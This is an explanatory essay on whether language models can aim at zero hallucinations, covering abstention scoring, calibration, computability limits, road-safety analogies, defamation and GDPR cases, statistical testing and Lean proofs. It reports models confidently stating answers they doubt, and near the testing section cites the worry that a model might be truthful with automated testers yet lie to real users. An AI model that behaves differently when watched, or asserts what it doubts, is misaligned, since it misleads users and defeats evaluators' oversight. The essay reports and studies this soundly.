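Kalai and colleagues describe a question-answer database with a calculator. It does better than a model that declines every question, because it answers the questions on its list and the arithmetic problems it can solve, and declines only the rest.

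A competent programmer could build such a system in an afternoon, so the goal of zero errors is attainable, and therefore coherent, for a system that still answers some questions. It could even do any sum that fits in its memory.

But people ask chatbots about many other things. If 30 of a user's 1,000 questions are sums or appear on the list, the system's coverage is 3%. Its makers could add more entries, but each new entry might be wrong, and some, such as the name of the current prime minister, would go out of date.

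A language model could write the replies and a second program could filter them, as in the example of the capital cities. This would address a sceptic who may say that a lookup table with a calculator is hardly a language model, but coverage would be no higher. It is still an open question how many of people's real questions a system could answer without ever being wrong.

### Putting a price on wrong answers

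Most tests of language models measure accuracy, the share of all questions that a model answers correctly. "I don't know" earns nothing on these tests, while a wild guess might earn a point, so a model maximizes its expected score by never abstaining. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential tests and found that nine give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, scores replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. Its instructions suggest 3 or 4 points for a reply that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 for a fair one with some hallucinations, so an honest "I don't know" may still score lower.

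Accuracy can be a misleading way to compare models. Kalai and colleagues tested two of OpenAI's models on SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, was right on 20.6% of the questions and wrong on 76.8%. GPT-5-mini was right on 16.0% and wrong on 20.8%, and declined to answer the rest. o4-mini was more accurate, but GPT-5-mini would score higher if the test deducted just a tenth of a point for each wrong answer.

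Some human exams already deduct marks for wrong answers, including several national entrance exams in India and, in earlier years, the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues propose doing the same for models and stating the rule in the question. The model is told to answer only if its confidence exceeds a target *t*, and its answer is scored as follows:

- 1 point if it is right;
- −*t*/(1 − *t*) points if it is wrong;
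- 0 points for "I don't know".

Suppose that a model has a probability *p* of being right. Its expected score for answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*).

Since 1 − *t* is positive for any target below 1, this is greater than zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. Answering therefore beats abstaining only when the model's confidence exceeds the target.

| Confidence target *t* | Penalty for a wrong answer |
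|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 9 |
| 0.99 | 99 |
| 0.995 | 199 |

(The 2025 preprint prints a penalty of 2 for *t* = 0.75, which would make answering worthwhile at any confidence above two-thirds. The version in Nature has the correct figure of 3.)

The penalty quantifies the choice James described. With a penalty of 9, one wrong answer cancels out nine right ones. The right penalty depends on the use. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the capacity of a lift, and that overstating the capacity is worse than making a small mistake while helping a student revise. Users rarely say how sure they want a model to be, so outside a test the model has to infer the stakes.

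As *t* approaches 1, the penalty grows without limit. A model that is 99.99% sure that Canberra is the capital of Australia should answer if the penalty is 5,000 but abstain if it is 10,000. For any confidence below 100%, a high enough penalty makes abstaining the better choice. At *t* = 1 the formula would divide by zero, but an equivalent rule gives 1 point for a right answer, *t* points for abstaining and nothing for a wrong answer. With *t* = 1, abstaining earns as much as a right answer, so a model that is never completely certain should never answer.

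Punishing errors without limit is different from wanting a model to make none. A model that is 99% sure of each of 50 answers has about a 61% chance of getting them all right, if its errors are independent. If it does, it has made no errors, even though it risked one with each answer. With 500 such answers, the chance falls below 1%.

### One thousand questions

An example shows what a model loses by abstaining. Suppose a model faces 1,000 questions and is 99% confident of its answers to 500 of them, 80% confident of 300 and 40% confident of 200. Suppose too that it is calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. If it answers every question, the expected number of errors is 5 in the first group, 60 in the second and 120 in the third, or 185 in all.

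| Confidence target | Questions answered | Expected right | Expected wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 815 | 185 |
| 0.5 | 800 | 735 | 65 |
| 0.9 | 500 | 495 | 5 |
| 0.995 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A model gives up more right answers for each error it avoids as fewer errors remain. Raising the target from 0 to 0.5 avoids 120 wrong answers but loses 80 right ones, which most people would think worthwhile. Raising it to 0.9 avoids another 60 wrong answers but loses another 240 right ones, or four for each error avoided. Removing the last 5 errors loses 495 right answers, or 99 for each.

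The model can't avoid those 5 errors by declining fewer questions, because it can't tell which of the 500 answers are wrong. If a search tool or better training let it separate 400 answers that were certainly right from 100 that were 95% likely to be right, it could decline those 100 questions and answer the other 400 without error. The number of questions a model must decline to avoid errors therefore depends on how well it can distinguish what it knows from what it doesn't. A model can get better at this without learning any new facts about the world.

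A badly calibrated model does worse. Suppose it assigns 95% confidence to its answers to the 300 questions in the middle group, when only 80% of those answers are correct. With a target of 0.9, it will answer those questions too and make 65 errors instead of 5.

### What models do when they can decline

Kalai and colleagues tested a simple way to make models abstain more. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first answer, and otherwise it abstained. The table shows the results for four models as rounded percentages of all questions, calculated from the published scores.

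| Model | Right | Wrong | Right, with the check | Wrong, with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 61 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 42 | 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 36 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 34 | 20 |

GPT-5 lost 7 percentage points of right answers and avoided 30 points of wrong ones. All four models avoided more wrong answers than they lost right ones, as the imaginary model did when it stopped answering the questions it was least sure of. But all four lost accuracy, so a developer who competes on accuracy has a reason not to use the check. None came close to zero errors, because a model can make the same mistake twice.

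The researchers then stated the scoring rule in each question. The models abstained more often as the penalty rose, but not often enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative average scores without the consistency check, so each would have scored higher by declining every question. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than three-quarters of a model's definite answers were right. The models were therefore badly overconfident, since the instructions made answering worthwhile only above that level of confidence.

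The newer models that have replaced these four still make many errors, according to figures published in 2026. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview answered 70.2% of questions correctly on SimpleQA Verified, Haas and colleagues' cleaned-up version of the test, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online digest of the model's system card (the developer's report on its abilities and risks). On a deliberately hard test in 12 languages, the model answered "Unsure" to 55.2% of the questions but still got 12.1% wrong, which is more than a quarter of the questions it gave a definite answer to.

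Published "hallucination rates" may not be shares of all questions. The website Live in the Future reports rates of 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7 on AA-Omniscience, a test of knowledge in 42 fields. Each rate is the share of questions the model answered wrongly, out of those it did not answer correctly. GPT-5.5 answered 57% of all the questions correctly, so it was wrong on about 37% and declined about 6%. A model that answered 99 of 100 questions correctly and got the other one wrong would have a hallucination rate of 100%.

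Newer models don't always abstain more. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that, without access to outside sources, the model declines factual questions less often than Mythos 5. It gives more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score (right answers minus wrong ones) is slightly lower. Mythos 5.1 therefore looks better than Mythos 5 if only accuracy counts, about the same if each wrong answer loses one point, and clearly worse if each loses nine.

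In the system card for another 2026 model, Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. Some of those answers may have been right. But if a model's internal states indicate doubt, developers may be able to prevent some errors by getting it to express that doubt, without teaching it new facts.

### Sentences that a program has to miss

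The model in the thousand-question example had to leave some questions unanswered because it lacked knowledge. In mathematics, even a program with all the relevant axioms and as much memory as it needs must leave some questions unanswered. Takuma Imamura explains why in the April 2026 note *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, which applies a result known since the 1950s to systems that can abstain.

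A mathematical theory is a set of axioms and everything that follows from them. A sentence is *provable* if it follows from the axioms and *refutable* if its negation does. Suppose a theory is consistent, has axioms that a program could list, and contains enough arithmetic to describe how programs run. Ordinary arithmetic with addition and multiplication is an example. Now suppose a program replies "yes", "no" or "I don't know" to every sentence in finite time. We would like it to say "yes" to every provable sentence and "no" to every refutable one. It can say "I don't know" to the rest.

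By Imamura's theorem, no program can do this. One way to see why is to construct a sentence *G* that amounts to "The program does not reply 'yes' to this sentence."

- If the program replies "yes" to *G*, the theory can prove that it does by following the program's steps. That refutes *G*, so the program should have replied "no".
- If the program replies "no" or "I don't know", the theory can prove that it didn't reply "yes". That is what *G* states, so *G* is provable and the program should have replied "yes".

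The program can still avoid error by replying "I don't know" to *G*, but *G* is then a provable sentence that it has failed to answer. Its makers could add *G* to a list of special cases, but the resulting program would miss a new sentence. Every such program must miss infinitely many sentences, because if it missed only finitely many, a list could cover them all.

A program with no deadline can do better. It can generate all possible proofs one after another, replying "yes" when it finds a proof of the sentence and "no" when it finds a refutation. If the axioms are true, it never makes an error, and it eventually answers every provable or refutable sentence. But if someone asks it about the continuum hypothesis, which the standard axioms of set theory neither prove nor refute, it will run forever and the user will never find out whether to keep waiting. Imamura shows that for some harder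 families of questions, even a program with no deadline can't answer every question without error.

Weaker theories don't have this problem. *Presburger arithmetic* deals with whole numbers and addition but leaves out multiplication. It can express the fact that every number is even or odd, by saying that every number is either the sum of a number with itself or one more than such a sum. In 1930 Mojżesz Presburger published a method that determines whether any sentence of this theory is true or false. A program that follows his method can answer all of them without error, given enough time and memory.

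Whether a model must give up coverage to avoid all errors depends on the subject. The theorem doesn't establish how large the gap is on the questions people actually ask, and Imamura notes that it gives no estimate of how often real models hallucinate. A language model may still do poorly where a perfect method exists. For birthdays and dissertation titles, missing evidence is a much more common reason to abstain than limits on what programs can compute. Kalai and colleagues likewise expect that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some real questions have no answer that anyone could find.

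### When "I don't know" is untrue

The argument so far has treated abstention as free from error. Michał Karpowicz questions this in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*. In his example, a model has information that two countries were negotiating and that one of them wanted a trade agreement, but none about the outcome. The reply "I'm not certain about any aspects of these negotiations" therefore denies having information that the model does have.

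This objection to that reply is fair, because "I'm not certain about any aspects" is a statement about the speaker and can be false. A witness who says "I don't remember" to avoid a question may be committing perjury. If a model can be said to know things, a model that answers "I don't know" to every question will say something false whenever it knows the answer.

The objection doesn't rule out the zero-error goal, because a model can decline without describing its own knowledge. For example, it can say "I won't answer that" or return a blank reply. Karpowicz's own example also includes a better reply, that the countries were negotiating a trade agreement but the model doesn't know the outcome. This reply is entirely true and gives the user all the relevant information the model has. Karpowicz's complaint is that users may find it less satisfying than an invented outcome, which is a drawback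 but not an error.

Developers can also tell a model to guess, to test whether it really can't answer the questions it declines. When Kalai and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to give its best guess on SimpleQA, the share of questions it declined fell from 63.2% to 1.5%. The share it answered correctly rose by only 5.8 percentage points, while the share it answered wrongly rose by 55.9. If the instruction didn't change the other answers much, only about one in eleven of the new answers was right, so GPT-5-mini had mostly been declining questions it couldn't answer.

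Karpowicz's formal measure of hallucination compares a reply with the correct answer and adds up the facts that are missing and those that don't belong. Suppose the correct answer contains three equally important facts. A reply that gives two of them and invents nothing scores 1, and so does a reply that gives all three and adds one invention. A user who wants to rely on every sentence would much prefer the incomplete reply, but the measure doesn't reflect that preference because it merges James's two commands into one number.

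The paper's impossibility theorem treats the parts of a model as bidders in an auction who compete to shape the answer. "Truthfulness" here means that each part does best by reporting the information it holds. Karpowicz proves that when all the parts compete over the same fact, no way of combining their reports can have this property along with three other desirable ones. He states explicitly that the theorem doesn't prove that the output must be factually wrong.

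### Saying "probably"

A model that isn't sure can hedge ("probably 1912"), give a less precise answer ("in the autumn" instead of "30 September") or ask what the user means, rather than answer flatly or decline. These replies seem to let it avoid errors without losing coverage.

A model can also avoid errors by giving a less precise answer, which is still true or false in the ordinary sense. If Adam Kalai was born in the autumn, "in the autumn" is true. It tells the user less than the date would, but more than "I don't know". Less precise answers preserve coverage, which counts any definite answer, but each one tells the user less.

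Hedges are harder to assess because "It was probably 1912" can be read in two ways. It may mean that the evidence favours 1912, which can be true even if the event happened in 1913. Or it may be a cautious way of asserting 1912, which would be false in that case. If evaluators adopt the first reading, the model in the thousand-question example can answer everything by saying "there is a 99% chance", "an 80% chance" or "a 40% chance". Because the model is calibrated, all 1,000 statements will be true, even though 185 of the answers in them are wrong.

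Hedged answers are useful in the same way as weather forecasts, because a user who is told "80%" can decide whether to check further. But a user who follows all 1,000 answers will still be misled 185 times. If the goal was to stop people from forming false beliefs about birthdays and dates, counting hedged errors as successes doesn't achieve it. Hedges can also be false. If a model attaches "80%" to 300 answers and only half are right, that figure misrepresents the model's evidence, though nobody could discover this from one answer.

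Kalai and colleagues give two extreme cases to show that calibration is no substitute for avoiding errors. A model that always answers wrongly and states 0% confidence is perfectly calibrated, while a model that always answers correctly and states 0% confidence never hallucinates but has the worst possible calibration. They also observe that some users disregard warnings about low confidence, so for many purposes a model should withhold low-confidence answers. Stating a probability can also sound odd, as in their preprint's example of a model that says it is "1/365 certain" of a birthday.

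Hedging also doesn't settle what a user should do when they have to act. If a child has just swallowed an unknown berry, telling the parent "it is 80% likely to be harmless" may be true, but it is dangerous if it persuades them to wait. A better reply would be that the model can't identify the berry safely and that the parent should call a poison centre now. This avoids a risky claim about the berry and is far more useful than "I don't know".

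Experiments by Nirman and colleagues, cited by Imamura, found that many people prefer falsehoods stated confidently, or without any sign of doubt, to an admission that the model doesn't know. A company that makes its model decline or hedge more often may therefore lose customers to a competitor whose model guesses.

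## What does a target of zero mean in practice?

A company that advertises "zero hallucinations" could be promising several different things. The differences show when a customer finds a mistake.

| Meaning of "zero" | What the company commits itself to | If the model states one falsehood |
|---|---|---|
| A guarantee | The model will never assert a falsehood | The company has broken its promise |
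| A limit to approach | The error rate will keep falling | Nothing follows, as long as the rate is still falling |
| No acceptable error | No number of errors counts as good enough | The company has to look for the cause and try to remove it |
| A standard of conduct | The company and its model will take proper care | The company is at fault only if that care was missing |

Only the guarantee is a prediction that the model will make no errors. A company can adopt any or all of the other three and still expect some errors.

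### Zero deaths on the road

Olsson uses the example of Vision Zero, the goal of no road deaths or serious injuries that Sweden's parliament adopted in 1997. Sweden treated zero as a limit rather than a guarantee, and set interim targets, such as no more than 220 deaths in 2020 (223 people died in 2019). It also declared that any preventable death is morally unacceptable, and made the people who design roads and vehicles mainly responsible for preventing such deaths.

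Vision Zero aims to eliminate deaths and serious injuries on the road, not all crashes, because its planners assume that drivers will always make mistakes. They replaced traffic lights with roundabouts, which tend to produce more collisions but fewer deaths because cars go through them more slowly. A similar policy for language models would tolerate some trivial errors, such as a wrong birthday, and concentrate on falsehoods that could seriously hurt someone. This can conflict with aiming for zero errors if a change to a model prevents a few dangerous errors but adds many trivial ones.

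According to Rosencrantz, Edvardsson and Hansson (2007), in *Vision Zero*, the most common criticism of the goal is that it is irrational. Critics say that goals should be attainable. In *Utopian Goals*, Edvardsson Björnberg (2008) examines four objections to unattainable goals, then cautiously defends such goals. One worry is that people stop trying when they realise they can't succeed. Robert Long, who writes about workplace safety, argued in 2012 that targets of zero harm make workers cynical. Belin, however, suggests in a thesis on Vision Zero that even unrealistic numerical targets may inspire people to do more than they otherwise would. Rosencrantz and colleagues require only that a goal be *approachable*, meaning that people can get closer to it. Freedom and equality are approachable, although no country will ever fully achieve them.

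Another criticism, raised by the Norwegian researcher Rune Elvik in 1999, is that eliminating road deaths could use up so much money that more people would die of other causes. The figures behind this warning are doubtful, because they assume that any loss of income raises mortality in a predictable way. But money spent on one danger is not available for another, and a developer faces a similar choice when removing a model's last few errors means it has to decline more questions.

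Sidney Dekker, another writer on safety, pointed out that a target of zero accidents can tempt an organisation to hide them. A company that rewards its staff for reporting no hallucinations could similarly tempt them to define "hallucination" more narrowly or test the model on easier questions.

All these critics understand what zero deaths would be. They argue that Sweden can't get there, or that trying will do harm.

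### Expecting errors while aiming at none

It may still seem irrational to aim at no errors while being sure there will be some. David Makinson (1965) described a similar case in *The Paradox of the Preface*. An author has checked every claim in a long book and believes each one. The author also knows that long books nearly always contain mistakes, and apologises in the preface for the ones that remain. If the claims are *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₙ, the author believes all of them and also believes

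¬(*p*₁ ∧ *p*₂ ∧ … ∧ *p*ₙ),

that is, that they are not all true. These beliefs can't all be true together, yet each of them seems reasonable.

An author who is 99% sure of each of 1,000 independent claims in a book has only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of being right about them all, just as a model that is 99% sure of each of 500 answers is very unlikely to get every one right. The author should therefore be far more confident that the book contains an error than that any particular claim is true. Some philosophers conclude that a person can rationally hold beliefs that contradict one another when taken together. Others say that beliefs must be consistent, so the author should believe only that each claim is very probable. On both views, the author has no reason to remove any particular claim.

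Makinson's paradox is about beliefs rather than goals. In *Two Faces of Intention*, the philosopher Michael Bratman (1984) distinguished trying to do something from intending to do it. He imagined someone playing two video games at once and trying to hit a target in each, knowing that the games are linked so that nobody can hit both. It still makes sense to try for each target, since that gives the player the best chance of hitting one. But Bratman denied that the player *intends* to hit both, because people build further plans on their intentions, and it would be foolish to plan on hitting both.

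A developer can try to make every answer true while being sure that some won't be. But it would be foolish to rely on complete success. For example, a hospital that buys the model should still have a pharmacist check its advice on doses.

The preface paradox also applies to a model's statements about itself. Suppose a model asserts, "At least one of my other answers is false." If this is true, another answer is an error, and if it is false, the statement itself is an error. Either way, the model misses the zero-error goal. It can avoid this problem by saying that its answers *may* contain mistakes, which doesn't imply that they do.

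### When getting closer makes things worse

If an ideal is out of reach, getting as close to it as possible may not be the next best thing, though people often assume it is. In *The General Theory of Second Best* (1956), the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster considered an ideal that requires several conditions to hold at once. They showed that if one condition can't be met, the best achievable outcome will generally depart from the others too. For example, an ideal market has no monopolies and no pollution. If nobody can stop a factory from polluting, breaking up its monopoly may do harm, because competing factories would produce more goods and more smoke.

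The corresponding ideal for language models is a model that never states a falsehood and users who never waste time checking what it tells them. As long as the model still makes errors, users are better off doing some checking, but they may check less as it improves. Li and colleagues call this the *accuracy paradox*. They argue that a more accurate model can give people a false sense of certainty, so that they stop questioning it.

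Some invented figures show how this could happen. Assume that users who check an answer always catch the error if there is one.

| Error rate | Share of answers that users check | Errors missed per 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 20 |
| 4% | 20% | 32 |
| 1% | None | 10 |
| 0% | None | 0 |

When the error rate falls from 10% to 4%, users miss more errors, because they reduce their checking faster than the error rate falls. The improvement could still be worthwhile, since they also save a lot of time. If the rate falls further to 1%, they are better off than they were at 10%, even though they no longer check anything.

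The theorem means that a lower error rate is not enough to show that people will believe fewer falsehoods. Showing that also requires finding out how people use the model. The theorem doesn't imply that more accurate models are usually worse, and Li and colleagues don't want developers to stop improving accuracy. Zero has the best result in the table, so the figures are not evidence against zero itself.

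### Avoiding negligent falsehoods

*Truthful AI* defines perfect truthfulness in a way that matches the zero-error goal, but Evans and colleagues think it is impossible in practice and don't propose holding developers to it. Their proposed standard of conduct is that AI systems should avoid *negligent falsehoods*, which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false, when an AI system could feasibly have recognised this.

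A claim with a 60% chance of being true can still be "unacceptably likely" to be false if the model states it as certain. The acceptable risk of error can also vary with the subject, so that legal advice has to meet a stricter standard than television recommendations.

To judge a statement, evaluators first estimate how likely it is to be false, using everything now known, including evidence that appeared after the model generated it. If the statement is ambiguous, they weigh each reading by how likely a listener was to take it that way. For example, "Mount Everest is the biggest mountain in the world" is true if "biggest" means tallest but false if it means largest in volume.

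The evaluators then ask whether an AI system could have avoided a false claim at the time. One method is to put other systems in the same position. Evans and colleagues imagine a sales program that claims its hats block almost all ultraviolet light, when they block only one type, UVB. If nearly every other sales program would have described the hats more truthfully, or answered "I don't know", the claim was negligent.

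This method fails when all the programs in a trade have the same reason to exaggerate. Evans and colleagues therefore suggest a second method, in which the evaluators and a set of benchmark AI systems each score a statement's accuracy from 0 to 1. A statement is negligent if both scores fall below a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.3 and the evaluators give a claim 0.1. The claim was negligent if the benchmark systems give it 0.2, but an understandable mistake if they give it 0.8.

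Neither method adjusts for how capable the model is, because that would let companies escape blame by releasing weak ones. The standard also rises as the benchmark systems improve, so a claim that was excusable one year may be negligent a few years later.

The standard leaves out a great deal:

- False statements that no current system could have recognised as doubtful don't count, so a model can meet the standard and still miss the zero-error goal.
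- Misleading truths and omissions don't count either. Evans and colleagues hope that users can deal with these by asking follow-up questions, such as whether a day of independent research would significantly change their minds.
- A model may say almost anything if it adds enough caveats. The paper would allow "It seems to me that the Earth is flat", provided the model adds that almost every scientist disagrees.
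- The model's motives and the harm it causes are irrelevant, which makes violations easier to establish but treats a careless slip and a calculated deception alike.

Evaluators also have to understand a subject at least as well as the model does. When *Truthful AI* appeared in 2021, a group of human experts could outdo AI on almost any question. That is no longer true in some fields. GPT-6 Astra, for example, corrected the physicists' answer key. Evans and colleagues expected this, and proposed that evaluators eventually use trusted AI systems to check untrusted ones. They also worried that a government could capture whatever body decides what is true and use it for censorship or propaganda.

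No government appears to have adopted the standard or set up the bodies that Evans and colleagues proposed for certifying models and ruling on complaints. Courts and privacy regulators have instead been applying older laws to false statements by chatbots.

### What the law requires

The American radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that Walters had been accused of embezzling money from a gun-rights group. A court in Georgia ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. Tedone (2026), in *One year on, what Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations*, gives three independent reasons for the ruling: no reasonable reader in the journalist's position would have taken the output as fact, Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at least negligent, and he could not prove any damage.

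On negligence, the judge cited the opinion of an expert supplied by OpenAI that the company leads the industry in trying to reduce mistakes, according to the ABA Journal. The judge also noted OpenAI's warnings to users. Goldman points out in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* that the court refused to make a developer automatically liable for everything its model hallucinates. So the law the court applied does not require developers to guarantee that their models never hallucinate.

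The court judged negligence by how careful the *company* had been, whereas Evans and colleagues, in *Truthful AI*, would judge it by whether other systems would have avoided the *statement*. A careful company can still release a model that makes a doubtful statement most rival models would have avoided. Both tests rely on comparisons, though, and Goldman warns that comparing a company with its industry raises expensive questions, such as which companies belong to the industry and whether they should all have adopted a better but less common method.

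A court in Munich was stricter, ruling in 2026 that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with search results, are Google's own words and that Google is liable for false claims in them (Stanciuc, 2026, *Google is liable for its AI Overviews, German court rules*). Google is challenging the decision (MediaPost, 2026, *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of False AI-Generated Claims*).

Article 5(1)(d) of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. Organisations must take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay. The target is therefore zero errors about any person, but organisations only have to do what is reasonable to meet it. A company can't justify leaving a false claim about somebody uncorrected by pointing to a low average error rate.

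The privacy group noyb has used this article in two complaints against OpenAI. In April 2024 it complained that ChatGPT gave the wrong date of birth for an unnamed public figure. Max Schrems, noyb's founder, confirmed to Fortune that he was that figure. Fortune's *Meta archnemesis turns his attention to OpenAI hallucinations* (2024) reports that he had asked OpenAI to stop ChatGPT from giving the wrong date, and that the company replied this was impossible. noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024) quotes OpenAI's explanation that factual accuracy "remains an area of active research".

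The second complaint, from March 2025, concerns Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who asked ChatGPT who he was. It falsely answered that he had killed two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, tried to kill a third, and been sentenced to 21 years in prison (Fortune, 2025). On his behalf, noyb asked Norway's regulator to make OpenAI delete the output and adjust its model "to eliminate inaccurate results". If that phrase covers everything ChatGPT says about people, noyb is asking for something close to a guarantee of accuracy.

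Neither complaint has led to a published decision. Both went to Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which became OpenAI's lead regulator in Europe in February 2024 because the company's European base is in Dublin. The complaint about Schrems's birthday reached a complaint-handling unit there in January 2025 and was still pending late that year, according to noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*. Jansen's *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* notes that the Commission was still handling the Norwegian case in October 2026.

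Regulators have commented on accuracy more than they have enforced it. Silicon Republic's *ChatGPT still not meeting EU data accuracy standards, says EDPB* (2024) reported that a European task force concluded in May 2024 that OpenAI's measures were "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle". Italy's regulator fined OpenAI €15 million later that year, but for other violations, such as using personal data in training without legal grounds. A court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026. PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026) explains that the court didn't consider whether OpenAI had broken the law, because it found that the case belonged to the Irish regulator. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), the fine had been the only final decision in Europe about the period when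 ChatGPT was launched.

Lawyers also disagree about whether the accuracy duty, which covers only personal data, applies to invented claims at all. According to Jansen's article, this depends on whether the output appears factual or fictional. The answer about Holmen used his full name and some details that resembled his real life. He would have a harder case to bring if the output had been a short story about a murderer who happened to share his name. The zero-error goal similarly counts only what a model presents as fact.

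### How many correct answers are enough?

Regulators and customers may want evidence that a model rarely makes errors, and not only that its developer took care. The obvious test is to ask it many questions and count the mistakes. Suppose the model's true error rate is *p* and its errors are independent. The chance that it gets *n* answers right in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. This chance falls to 5% when

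*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. If a model gives *n* answers with no errors, we can say with 95% confidence that its error rate is below about 3/*n*, because a model with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of making none.

Showing that a model makes fewer than 1 error in 10,000 answers therefore takes about 30,000 answers with no errors, or about 47,000 with one error. A model that comfortably meets the requirement can still fail the test. If its true error rate is 1 in 30,000, it has only about a 37% chance of giving 30,000 answers without a mistake.

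Reading 30,000 answers by hand is slow, so evaluators use a program to grade them, often another language model. If the grader wrongly flags 0.5% of correct answers, it will raise about 150 false alarms even if the model has made no errors. If the model's true error rate is 1 in 10,000, there will also be about three real errors, and people will have to check about 153 flagged answers to find them. They can't simply trust the answer key, because it may contain errors too.

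The grader can also miss errors. If it catches only 80% of them, then 30,000 answers with no confirmed errors support a limit of about 1 in 8,000 instead of 1 in 10,000. To calculate this limit, evaluators need to know what share of errors the grader misses, which they can learn only by having people check a sample of the answers it passed.

The calculation also assumes that the test questions resemble the ones people will ask. We would learn very little about a model's medical advice from 30,000 questions about capital cities. If the test consists of 300 questions, each phrased in 100 ways, a model that knows one answer will probably get all 100 versions right. The test is then closer to 300 independent trials than to 30,000. Evans and colleagues add that a model might be truthful with automated testers and lie to real people. They suggest searching each system's first few hundred real conversations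 for falsehoods, if the users agree. This would make the test more realistic, but finding no falsehoods in 300 conversations would show only that fewer than about 1% of the system's conversations contain one.

No number of correct answers can show that the error rate is exactly zero, because 3/*n* is always greater than zero. Evans and colleagues also consider searching for the inputs on which a model does worst. They doubt that any model like today's could pass such a test if no negligent falsehoods were allowed. They propose requiring that a model never lie to cover up an earlier mistake, a weaker standard that evaluators could test with automatic follow-up questions.

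Testing every possible question can show that a program makes no errors, if there are few enough questions. For example, there are 10,000 ways to multiply two whole numbers from 0 to 99. If a program always gives the same answer to the same question, and someone has checked that all 10,000 answers are correct, it will never get one of these products wrong.

### Where guarantees exist

A proof can cover infinitely many cases, which testing cannot do. Mathematicians increasingly write proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's AI, Claude (Understanding AI, November 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean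 and Mathlib communities (November 2026) certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Michael Rubinstein (November 2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that outside computer checks also confirmed a later version, which has only 76,000 lines.

Language models make many mistakes when they write proofs, but Lean rejects any proof that contains a faulty step. Nobody has to trust Claude or read 17 million lines to know that the theorem follows from the axioms. Lean works like the filter that lets through only capital cities on a checked list, except that it verifies new results instead of looking up old ones.

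The guarantee applies to the formal statement, and people still have to make sure that the statement means what they intended. The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which for some complex numbers *s* is the infinite sum

ζ(*s*) = 1/1<sup>*s*</sup> + 1/2<sup>*s*</sup> + 1/3<sup>*s*</sup> + …

The sum converges only if the real part of *s* is greater than 1. Mathematicians use a standard method to extend ζ to all other values except *s* = 1. The hypothesis is that ζ(*s*) = 0 only when *s* is −2, −4, −6 and so on, or has a real part of 1/2.

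Suppose someone entered only the sum into Lean and forgot the extension. Lean's mathematics library gives an infinite sum the value 0 if it doesn't converge. The mistaken function would then be 0 at *s* = 0, which isn't on the list and doesn't have a real part of 1/2. Lean would accept a short proof that this version of the "Riemann hypothesis" is false. Every step would be correct, but the result wouldn't answer Riemann's question. Mathematicians can rule out this kind of mistake in a long proof by reading the definitions and the final statement, which are far shorter.

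Stating what people want from software is harder. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, October 2026) describes a project with Anthropic's partner Theorem in which Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it had found. One of the libraries is for RISC-V, a family of computer chips. Its proofs show that single-threaded test programs (ones that do only one thing at a time) built from the library can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

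Each condition in that result limits the guarantee. Many real programs run several tasks at once, and some receive larger inputs. A program that never makes a memory error can still give a wrong result. If a chatbot told a customer that the library "has been proved safe", the customer might think this covers larger inputs or other kinds of failure. The computer would have checked the proofs but not the chatbot's English summary.
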